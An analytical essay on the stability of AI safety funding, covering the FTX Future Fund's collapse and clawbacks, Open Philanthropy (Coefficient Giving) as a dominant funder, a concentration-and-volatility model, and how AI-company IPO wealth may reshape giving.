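A forecast of future funding can affect which grants a donor should make today. Suppose the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its funding, as Open Philanthropy usually assumes when it lacks better data. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to 1/F, where F is the total funding. If a donor comes to expect F to double, an extra dollar looks half as valuable, and the donor should accept projects that are half as good. If the new money then vanishes, the donor should return to the old standard, and some projects it has already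 approved will look like mistakes.

This happened with Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped buy as a conference centre. Berger says that FTX's huge commitments had made money seem abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's standard for grants, and that it would not have made this one under its later, higher standard. Open Philanthropy eventually asked the owner to sell the house. Berger doesn't think such a grant is a serious problem in itself, because if a funder's expected funding halves and all its past grants still meet the new standard, it was probably too cautious before.

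That defence is sound if the forecast was reasonable, but the forecast depended on one man's fortune in a young and volatile industry. The defence also means that the boom was larger than the Future Fund's own grants, since the fund encouraged another donor to spend more freely. It is hard to say how much larger, because the Abbey is the only grant that Berger describes in this way.

### The collapse

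By 1 September 2022, ten weeks before the fund collapsed, its staff had committed over $160 million and its regrantors over $50 million, about $210 million in all, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022).

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about whether FTX's business was legitimate. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

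The $160 million often given as the amount grantees stood to lose includes grants the fund had already paid and leaves out the regrantors' commitments. The unpaid amount must have been less than the total commitments, which were probably somewhat more than $210 million by November, and most of it had nothing to do with AI. The $1 billion a year and the tens of billions were only hopes. Losing them affected donors' plans, but no grantee could have been relying on a particular share of them.

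Another common figure is the more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic kept the cash, and FTX got shares that its bankruptcy estate could sell to repay customers. Counting the investment as lost charitable funding would exaggerate the loss to AI safety about eighteenfold.

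### Clawbacks

Grantees who had been paid risked a *clawback*, a legal demand from a bankruptcy estate to return the money. Clawbacks are meant to stop a failing company from favouring some people at the expense of everyone else it owes. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) explained that payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing could be clawed back. For FTX, that meant payments from 13 August 2022 onwards.

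Older grants were also at risk, because US bankruptcy law lets an estate challenge transfers from the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company was insolvent and received less than fair value in return. A donor gets nothing of financial value for a gift, so a charity can be liable even if it knew nothing of any fraud. State laws can allow challenges to even older transfers.

The largest known settlement among the fund's charitable grantees reached back well beyond the 90 days before FTX's bankruptcy. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism organisations, paid the estate $26,786,503, which was everything the two had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million and the American charity paid the rest. Effective Ventures said the money had come either from FTX or from donors who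 knew it would go towards the settlement, so new donors need not worry about paying for it.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers working on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. During Bankman-Fried's trial, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the FTX estate was looking into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $4 million in general support in April 2023, which would not have covered a full repayment.

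Individual grantees had less to fear than they probably thought. The estate had two years from the filing to bring claims, but in April 2023 a lawyer told Reuters that none of the grantees he had spoken to had received a formal demand. About a dozen people, with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, had contacted him. According to later court papers for the American charity's settlement, suing many of the smaller recipients of money it had passed on would have cost more than it was worth. But a student with a $20,000 grant couldn't have known this in November 2022. The careful course was to leave the money unspent, which meant it paid for no research even if nobody ever asked for it back.

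Some grantees also felt they owed the money to FTX's customers, whatever the law required. One student in the United States, who had received more than $150,000, told Reuters about trying to return it.

### Grantees who were never paid

Reuters found that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had Future Fund grants of over $100,000 each, and that grants for university projects totaled more than $13 million. Korbinian Kettnaker, one of the people affected, began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The fund had awarded him $158,000 for his fees and living costs but had paid none of it by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, and left on 1 February with his place on hold for the rest of the academic year.

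Kettnaker had a formal grant decision, which is usually a sensible basis for starting a degree. His case shows that a commitment is worth little when the donor has no separate fund to back it. An endowed foundation could still have paid him after losing half its assets.

The losses also affected people who had never applied to the fund, because it financed other grantmakers. For example, it gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for grants on nuclear weapons policy and other subjects. The fund's collapse may be why Longview withdrew its spending target for nuclear security the following month.

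### The rescue

Open Philanthropy soon invited applications from affected grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity, or building the community concerned with such risks. Both those who had never received their grants and those who wanted to set aside the money they had received, in case they had to return it, could apply. They could reuse what they had sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases.

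It judged applicants by its normal standard, which it expected to raise, and did not promise to replace lost grants. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants, but said it would consider the benefits of stability and continuity. This was a reasonable compromise, since some of the Future Fund's grants had been experiments that another donor had no duty to continue.

A reader of the announcement suggested that Open Philanthropy could help more cheaply by guaranteeing to cover any clawbacks. Most grantees would never face one, so the guarantee might cost little and let people spend their grants without worry. Another reader replied that a guarantee could encourage lawsuits, because an estate has little reason to sue a student with no money unless a rich donor has promised to pay. Open Philanthropy said it didn't expect to offer such a guarantee.

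Stern, who worked at Open Philanthropy, said other large donors could contribute to the rescue or ask to see particular kinds of application. He also announced that the deadline would move from 21 January to 1 June 2023. The extra months probably helped people who had some savings and only later found they couldn't replace the grant.

Open Philanthropy records $753,162 in grants to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions, enough for about 45 grants at the average size of Future Fund grants below $50,000. The whole rescue cost more, because Open Philanthropy lists its grants to affected organisations separately. Berger says the call also led his staff to strong opportunities across their work on catastrophic risks, so at least some of the Future Fund's projects survived under a new donor.

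### The rescuer's own losses

Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to rescue anyone. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's owner, lost value. It had regained half of the loss by March 2024. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell together in 2022, so having two large donors gave the field less protection than it seemed to.

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. It kept its existing commitments and continued to make some urgent grants. It said it was raising its standard for funding because its own capital had shrunk, more people were seeking grants, and the Future Fund's former grantees were likely to apply.

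Suppose a field has 100 projects of equal cost, ranked from best to worst. One donor can fund 50 and another 30, so together they fund the best 80. If the second donor disappears and the first keeps its budget, only the best 50 are still funded. If the first donor's budget then falls to 40 projects, the project ranked 45th also loses its funding, even though it may never have received money from the second donor.

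The pause ended after about seven weeks, at the end of December. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how Open Philanthropy, which he then led with Berger, had chosen its new standard. Staff ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months in the affected areas, along with some from funders linked to FTX, and decided how far down the list they could afford to fund. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by value, would clearly have passed, and another 30% would have passed under some conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed overall. He stressed that the other 45% weren't bad grants. He expected total spending in these areas to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a donor.

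Open Philanthropy could probably have done more to offset the shock. Karnofsky said its new rate of spending could roughly double and the available capital would still last about 20 years. He also said that if investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the initial capital each year exhausts it in about 20 years, while spending a little under 5% never does. On those figures, the new rate was about 4%, so a donor couple who wanted to give away nearly everything in their lifetimes were planning, for the time being, to spend at a rate that would preserve their capital in these areas.

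There were reasons for caution. Karnofsky expected the number of good projects to grow faster than the available money over the next few years, so the plan left room for growth. Nobody knew in December 2022 that Meta's shares would recover, and Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX period. But a temporary increase would have helped most in 2023, and one reader of the November announcement had asked for one.

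### How deep and how long was the dip?

No published series covers all AI safety funding in these years, but the main donors' records allow a rough comparison. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* adds up Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research by year, excluding grants for evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do).

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, AI safety | $32 million | none |
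| Open Philanthropy, technical safety without evaluations | $62 million | $43 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI safety | at most $23 million | $30 million |
| Total | $94–117 million | $73 million |

The 2022 figure is a range because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $23 million from 2019 to 2022, and it must have given some of that before 2022. On these figures, funding fell by 22% to 37% in a year. Without the Future Fund, it would have changed by no more than $12 million in either direction. The Future Fund therefore amplified the swing in funding, even though its money was new and most of its grantees were presumably glad to have it.

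The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor was Jaan Tallinn, gave more in 2023 than in the previous four years combined, which offset part of the fall in funding. Tallinn may have been responding to the gap or to the sudden public interest in AI, but the totals don't show which.

These figures mostly count awards, and payments would have fallen less sharply. Open Philanthropy often commits several years of money in one grant, as it did in 2021 with $11 million over five years for a research centre at Berkeley. A grantee in the middle of such a grant might not have noticed the fall in 2023. Some of the Future Fund's $32 million never reached anyone, which would make the real boom smaller and the fall shallower.

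Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell again in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* projected $10.8 million for the year, excluding evaluations, which was 83% less than in 2022. That overstates the decline, because about two thirds of the money was going to evaluations by then. If that share held, the full total would have been about $34 million, still at least 45% below 2022.

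FTX probably explains little of this second fall. Open Philanthropy's assets were recovering and it wanted to spend more on catastrophic risks, but it was short of staff. Berger says that its grants in that area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff working on them had only doubled. Its grantmakers later said that a staff shortage also explained the low level of technical safety grants. The direct effect of the collapse was probably worst in the first half of 2023 and mostly over within a year or so. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was awarding $409 million a year for AI safety.

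Someone on a four-month grant couldn't wait for that recovery the way an organisation with a large reserve could, but such people's losses barely show up in the funding totals. If none of the Future Fund's 119 smallest grants had been paid, the loss would have been about $2 million, which is less than the rounding error in most estimates of the field's income.

### Damage to reputations

Bankman-Fried had said that effective altruism inspired his giving, so the fraud reflected badly on the movement and on AI safety researchers associated with it. Fortune (2022) pointed out that a fair number of researchers at leading AI laboratories, and many of the billionaires funding those laboratories, shared at least some of the movement's beliefs. The purchase of Wytham Abbey made matters worse. Berger regrets not objecting to it, because people who had nothing to do with the purchase suffered when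 the press and public came to see the abbey as an "effective altruist castle".

The scandal also took up time. Effective Ventures commissioned a law firm to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of documents, the firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures then decided to split into independent organisations, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and expected this to take one to two years. Independence may make these organisations sturdier, but their staff had to spend some of that time setting up new legal entities and payrolls.

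It is much harder to tell whether the scandal reduced donations to AI safety, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The field lost funding and then, almost at once, gained public attention. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, several times what the Future Fund had committed to AI safety. In May the Center for AI Safety, which had taken FTX money, organised a statement on the risk of extinction from AI that hundreds of scientists and executives signed. The scandal evidently didn't prevent officials or prominent researchers from taking the subject seriously.

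Private donors were slower to respond. In March 2024, despite the publicity, Berger still saw little philanthropic money for catastrophic AI risks apart from Open Philanthropy's. He didn't attribute this to FTX, and there were few such donors before the scandal too.

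## Has one dominant funder kept AI safety money steady?

Having one dominant funder has kept AI safety money only partly steady. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and its interest has never depended on headlines. But its grants for technical research fell after its donors' shares lost value. They stayed low in 2024 because it lacked staff and had lost some faith in the work, then more than tripled in a year. If the field had had several funders of similar size, some would probably have been expanding while others hesitated.

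### Ahead of public attention

Hardly any other philanthropists took the risks of advanced AI seriously in 2015. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) quotes Karnofsky's 2016 estimate that transformative AI, meaning AI with world-changing effects, had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The whole AI safety field spent only about $9 million in 2017.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), a shortage of talented people and of clear ideas about what to do limited its early giving. It therefore paid mainly for training and new research centres. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It is now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full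 time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, but a donor who waited for public interest in AI safety would have started funding this training several years later.

ChatGPT drew public interest, and governments began to spend more on AI safety in 2023. Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell that year because its assets had fallen the year before, so its giving was accidentally countercyclical by the covariance test.

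Open Philanthropy's giving as a whole held up much better. It recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021, even though the stock market decline made it change its plans mid-year. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest people, but gave them $350 million, still more than the year before. Global health grantees therefore saw slower growth, while applicants working on AI risk faced a pause and a higher standard.

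### The slow year and the surge

Political interest in AI safety weakened in 2024. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks before releasing their systems, and forums in the US Senate led to no significant legislation. Meanwhile, technical research was becoming more useful because AI systems were now capable enough for researchers to test some long-predicted dangers directly. A steady private funder could have done a lot of good by expanding then.

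Open Philanthropy spent $46 million on technical safety that year, more than the partial-year projection had implied but at least a quarter less than in 2022. Berger later judged this pace too slow. Open Philanthropy had searched for a senior outside expert to run the programme without finding one. It had also been disappointed by the results of earlier grants, and was slow to notice that progress in AI had changed what such grants could achieve.

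| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | no figure yet |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |

The figures in the bottom row come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which counts biosecurity separately. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety grants before the recent expansion at about $336 million, or 12% of everything it had given. The organization will probably commit about three times that amount in 2026 alone.

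The growth in 2025 went against the political mood. In February the French government hosted an international AI summit that sidelined safety, though the two summits before it had been about AI safety. Coefficient published a detailed call for technical proposals, simplified the approval of grants under it, and made more than 200 of them. So Coefficient was responding to progress in AI, not to public attention, which it hadn't followed in 2015 either. The same progress also alarms voters and enriches other donors, so in future it may matter less which of the two Coefficient follows.

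Even Coefficient found it hard to predict its own giving. In a March 2026 letter, after praising his technical team for recovering from its "slow start", Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Staff had limited time, and he preferred to spend it on creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. But in August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. A research group that based its hiring plans on the letter would have underestimated the money available.

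Commitments also rise faster than researchers' income. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The two grants add about $138 million to total commitments but will pay out only about $58 million a year. Because such grants run for several years, several of the field's largest organisations will need renewals in 2028 and 2029, after hiring staff with money from the 2026 boom.

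Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the expansion: many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, and a wave of new philanthropic money may be on its way. It argues that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Starting early also spreads the growth over more years, which keeps adjustment costs down.

But the plan depends on a forecast of other people's giving, and the last such forecast, about the FTX Future Fund, was badly wrong. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the expected wave of giving to AI companies' stock market listings. If the wave turns out to be small, Coefficient will have helped to build organisations that only it can afford to support. Coefficient acknowledges that the wave's size and timing are uncertain, and most of these projects looked worth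 funding anyway.

### Who else gives

Manifund's figures, as they stood in August 2026, show how much the mix of funders may change in a single year.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
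| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | not given |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | not given |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 563 | 1,780 |

Some of these numbers are little more than guesses. The estimate for Longview is double what it gave in the first half of 2026. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is a judgement based on $130 million of grants announced so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes. The totals also count some money twice, such as Coefficient's support for BlueDot.

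The concentration index is about 0.55 for 2025, and Coefficient's 73% share accounts for nearly all of it. The index falls to about 0.38 for 2026 because Coefficient's share drops to 56%, even though its giving more than doubles.

The fall depends heavily on how much Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give. If each gave only half the amount projected in the table, the index would be 0.48. Correcting for the known overlap between Moskovitz's money and the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes almost no difference, because the sums are small next to Coefficient's billion.

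Funding was already concentrated in 2024. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists $111.2 million of AI safety funding that year, of which $63.6 million came from Open Philanthropy. It uses a narrower definition than Coefficient does, so the dollar amounts aren't comparable with those above, but the shares are still informative. The index was again about 0.55 for philanthropic funders alone. It falls to 0.36 when a US government research programme and two grant programmes backed by AI companies are included. Those three programmes came to only $23 million, but the field was small enough for that to lower the index noticeably.

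### How much would more funders help?

A lower index should make the field's income steadier, but how much steadier depends on whether the funders' fortunes move together. Suppose each funder's giving has the same volatility σ, meaning its standard deviation as a share of its own average, and each pair of funders has the same correlation ρ. Funder i supplies a share sᵢ of the total. The variance of the total, relative to its average, is then

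σ² × (sum of all sᵢ²) + ρσ² × (sum of all sᵢsⱼ for different funders i and j).

The sum in the first term is the concentration index, H. The shares add up to 1, so the sum in the second term must be 1 − H. Taking the square root gives

volatility of the total = σ√(H + ρ(1 − H)).

With a single funder, H is 1 and the field's funding is exactly as volatile as that funder's giving. With many small funders, H is close to 0 and the field's volatility approaches σ√ρ. The results below assume that each funder's giving has a volatility of 40%.

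| Correlation between funders | H = 0.55 (2025) | H = 0.38 (expected 2026) | H near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 30% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 36% | 33% |

If funders' giving is uncorrelated, the change expected in 2026 lowers the field's volatility from about 30% to 25%. With a correlation of 0.7, volatility falls only from about 37% to 36%, and even an unlimited number of small funders would leave it at 33%.

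Nobody has measured how closely the giving of large AI safety donors is correlated, and the few years of data are mixed. The field's two largest donors both lost money in 2022. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily invested in AI, which would keep the correlation high. But according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants rose from $46 million to $63.6 million between 2023 and 2024, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell from $30 million to $13.2 million, so their combined giving hardly changed. A single year proves little, but it shows that a second donor can have its own reasons to change its giving in the opposite direction.

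The formula also treats all funders as equally volatile, so it doesn't show the most effective remedy, which is a steadier Coefficient. With the expected 2026 shares and a correlation of 0.7, halving Coefficient's volatility alone to 20% would lower the field's volatility from 36% to about 25%. That is the same reduction as making all the funders independent of one another, and it requires only one of them to change. While Coefficient supplies over half the money, the field would gain more from steadier Coefficient funding than from ten more small donors.

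### Good Ventures changes its mind

Relying on one donor couple carries risks besides market crashes. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, announced that it would leave several smaller causes and, for the time being, not enter new ones. The causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, probably under $30 million, and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures said the work was valuable but it had expanded too fast for its leaders to keep up. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

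Neither organisation published a full list. One reader's list, in the comments on Berger's post about the decision, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), included wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Some work in AI safety and the community around it also lost funding.

In the same comments, Moskovitz told critics that each cause drew on his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, and that he had less of these than of money. During the expansion, he said, the capital had seemed almost infinite, and everyone had assumed that the other resources were too. He also felt responsible for what grantees did, and could not know them all well enough to judge.

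This was a tiny change in the field's total income, but it could be most of the funding for organisations in the affected areas. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* describes how this affected Rethink Priorities, a research group that had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to fund its research on insect welfare through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. A large funder's total can therefore stay steady while the small areas it supports lose nearly all their funding, as the nuclear field did when MacArthur left.

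Good Ventures has since reversed part of the decision. In October 2025 Berger reported that it was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of grants on right-of-centre AI policy. That was good news for people still working on these subjects, but it doesn't help those who left in the meantime. It is risky to build a career on a subject that one couple can stop funding and then return to within two years.

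In 2024, Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". He thought more donors would help directly, by adding other sources of money, and indirectly, by making it less tiring to be the largest one. A donor that is tired of answering for an entire field may withdraw, so sharing the field with others could make the largest donor's own funding steadier.

### Why smaller donors hold back

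A donor with $1 million may reasonably wonder what difference the money will make. Suppose a laboratory needs $5 million and Coefficient is willing to pay all of it. If the donor gives the laboratory $1 million, Coefficient gives $4 million and spends the other $1 million on the next project on its list. In effect, the donor has paid for the least promising grant that Coefficient chose to make. Some donors won't mind, but others will look for a cause where their choice affects what gets funded.

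This reasoning works only while grantees trust Coefficient to fill every gap, but Coefficient does not fill them all. After Good Ventures withdrew from some causes, Berger told other donors to expect better opportunities than before.

Open Philanthropy may also have discouraged new sources of funding more directly. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had repeatedly discouraged him from working on ways to bring in more funders. These included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a platform meant to let donors besides Tallinn distribute money. Open Philanthropy declined to fund Lightspeed's development, and Habryka largely stopped working on it.

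Open Philanthropy's decisions had cost Habryka's organisation money, so he was not neutral. Another reader pointed out that Tallinn could pay for his own grantmaking system, and that Open Philanthropy's money would not have made him more independent. But Moskovitz didn't dispute the account. He said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for lost time. When FTX arrived, he had felt that the field was gaining donors, and he became preoccupied with the problem again once FTX was gone.

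The donors who did arrive were small. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes several new grantmakers in 2023, including Lightspeed and Manifund's regranting programme. Four of them committed a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, some of which may have come from existing donors. That was less than a third of what the Future Fund had committed to AI safety alone. Three years later, Manifund found that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, so AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

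### Too few people to give it away

By 2026 Coefficient's main shortage was staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), who was recruiting for Coefficient's AI teams, estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that when Coefficient hires one person fewer than planned, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

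A reader who had been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund takes on people like him for a month or two to give away millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

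Muehlhauser gave several reasons why good organisations can still be short of money. Some are deliberately seeking other donors, because money from outside Coefficient is scarcer. Some could spend more, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Others have only recently found a use for more money, or are waiting until someone has time to assess them. He added that much of his team's work is deciding which organisations ought to exist and finding people to start them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

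The last point is persuasive. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a July 2026 appeal from Coefficient, says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want, including software to protect AI models from theft. A temporary grantmaker would have no promising proposals to choose from in those areas. But the reader was right about the organisations in the queue. If a good laboratory is waiting only because nobody has time to read its accounts, a quick decision by a part-time adviser is probably better than another year of waiting.

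Coefficient has moved some way towards his position. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

A shortage of staff helps keep funding stable because giving can't rise as fast as the donors' wealth. With enough staff, a funder can respond sooner to a real need, but a stock market boom also reaches grantees sooner. Where one funder dominates, its staffing problems affect the whole field. In 2024, one failed search for a senior hire helped hold down funding for technical safety research everywhere. Information security had a similar problem. Open Philanthropy recognised its importance early, but for years no one on staff was clearly responsible for it, and Berger thought they had probably been too slow to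 hire someone.

### The case for a patient funder

Concentration has advantages that the index doesn't measure. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has seen which ones worked. Grantees tell it things they would not publish. Ten new donors with $100 million each would have to learn this separately, and in the meantime they might well fund the same few famous organisations.

One large funder can also protect a field by refusing to fund projects that could embarrass everyone in it. A reader commenting on the Good Ventures decision argued that a field with many donors loses this ability, and that FTX's rapid grants had already done some of that damage. Moskovitz replied that having more funders spreads some of the risks. Both points seem right, but a funder that can keep out bad projects can also keep out good ones it doesn't understand. Habryka complained of this in 2024,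 saying that Good Ventures was excluding particular methods and associations rather than choosing priorities.

Moskovitz and Tuna didn't set out to be the only donors of their kind. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that when they began there was no real infrastructure for rich people with no fixed idea of where to give. Most advisers told them to follow their passions. They worked with GiveWell to create a separate organisation instead of hiring staff for their own foundation, partly because it might later serve other donors.

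Donors other than Good Ventures are now supplying more of the money, though mostly for causes other than AI so far. They supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million, or about a fifth, and Coefficient's team for working with them grew from two people to ten. But Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures alone to provide around $1 billion for AI in 2026, so Coefficient's AI grants still depend overwhelmingly on one fortune. He also said that Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions.

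If those donors follow Coefficient's advice, the field will have more independent sources of money but not many more independent opinions about how to spend it. That would protect grantees if Moskovitz's shares fell, but not if Coefficient's staff misjudged a whole area of research, as they did with technical safety in 2024. Moskovitz also now pays for part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, which other people recommend. This arrangement adds independent opinions without adding a new source of money. Lightcone Commons, the new fund in Manifund's table, does the same. Habryka announced it in 2026, and Moskovitz is one of its first donors.

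## Will AI-company wealth steady the field or tie it to the AI market?

AI-company wealth will probably bring AI safety far more money but make its funding less steady, because most of the new donors hold shares in the same few companies. Some of that unsteadiness may be useful, because if AI shares rise most when AI advances fastest, donors will have the most to give when the danger is greatest. But shares can also crash while the technology keeps advancing, and the field would then lose money just as it needed more.

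### Who has promised what

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that promise at $112 billion at the offer price, more than 60 times what Manifund expects all philanthropic funders together to spend on AI safety in 2026.

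Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the listing value of $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were the listing value, a 50% rise could more than double the fund's value, to about $158 billion (7% of $2.25 trillion). The announcement offers no extra shares after a fall, when grantees would need them more.

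The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so it can combine charitable grants with other kinds of giving. The 5% payout rule for private foundations doesn't cover such a company, so the fund wouldn't have to spend a minimum amount each year. A week after the announcement, the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

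The OpenAI Foundation already owns a 26% stake in OpenAI, which Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued at about $130 billion. If OpenAI lists at $1 trillion, the stake will be worth twice that. AI Resilience, one of the foundation's three main programmes, funds technical work on reducing AI's risks, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026. By late that month, the foundation's disbursements across all its programmes totalled about 0.15% of the value of its stake.

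#### Staff gifts and the lock-up

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. Olson reports that the match was three to one for early hires, and that the company says roughly half its staff take part. An early employee who gave shares worth $1 million would direct $4 million to charity. Anthropic pays its part in its own stock, so the other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

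Employees can put their gifts into *donor-advised funds*, accounts at a charity that makes grants on the donor's advice. Anthropic works with Daffy and other providers of these accounts. Donors get their tax deduction when they pay in but can wait years before recommending a grant, so researchers may not receive the money until long after it was donated.

A *lock-up*, which stops insiders from selling for a time after a listing, delays the money further. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may be very different by then. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed that Friday at $88.30. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, $150 billion and $119 billion at those prices. The fall of about $31 billion from the opening price was some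 17 times the field's expected philanthropic income for 2026. MarketWatch also warned that the locked-up shares could hold the price down over the following year, and donors who plan to sell in the spring could contribute to this.

### How much will reach AI safety?

Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Stan reports that Berger later projected roughly $40 billion, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Total US giving is about $617 billion a year (Stevens 2026, *In nearly 2 decades of leading philanthropy at the Milken Institute*), so $37 billion would add about 6%.

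The estimates assume fast spending. The founders' pledge, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake come to about $317 billion. A 5% annual payout would produce about $16 billion a year. Reaching $37 billion a year would take a payout of nearly 12%, or very large gifts from employees and from people at other AI companies.

Rich donors have rarely moved that quickly. *Slow Philanthropy*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, examines why so many of them give far less than they say they want to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to feel more urgency because they see AI as both dangerous and promising.

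Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, is more sceptical. She suspects that utilitarians who become rich will easily persuade themselves that spending on their own comfort serves the general good. She also cites a former Anthropic employee who recalled an interviewer asking whether he would commit two thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, without being sure whether the job depended on it. Someone who makes such a promise to get a job may not keep it once the money arrives, unless they have already given the shares to a charity.

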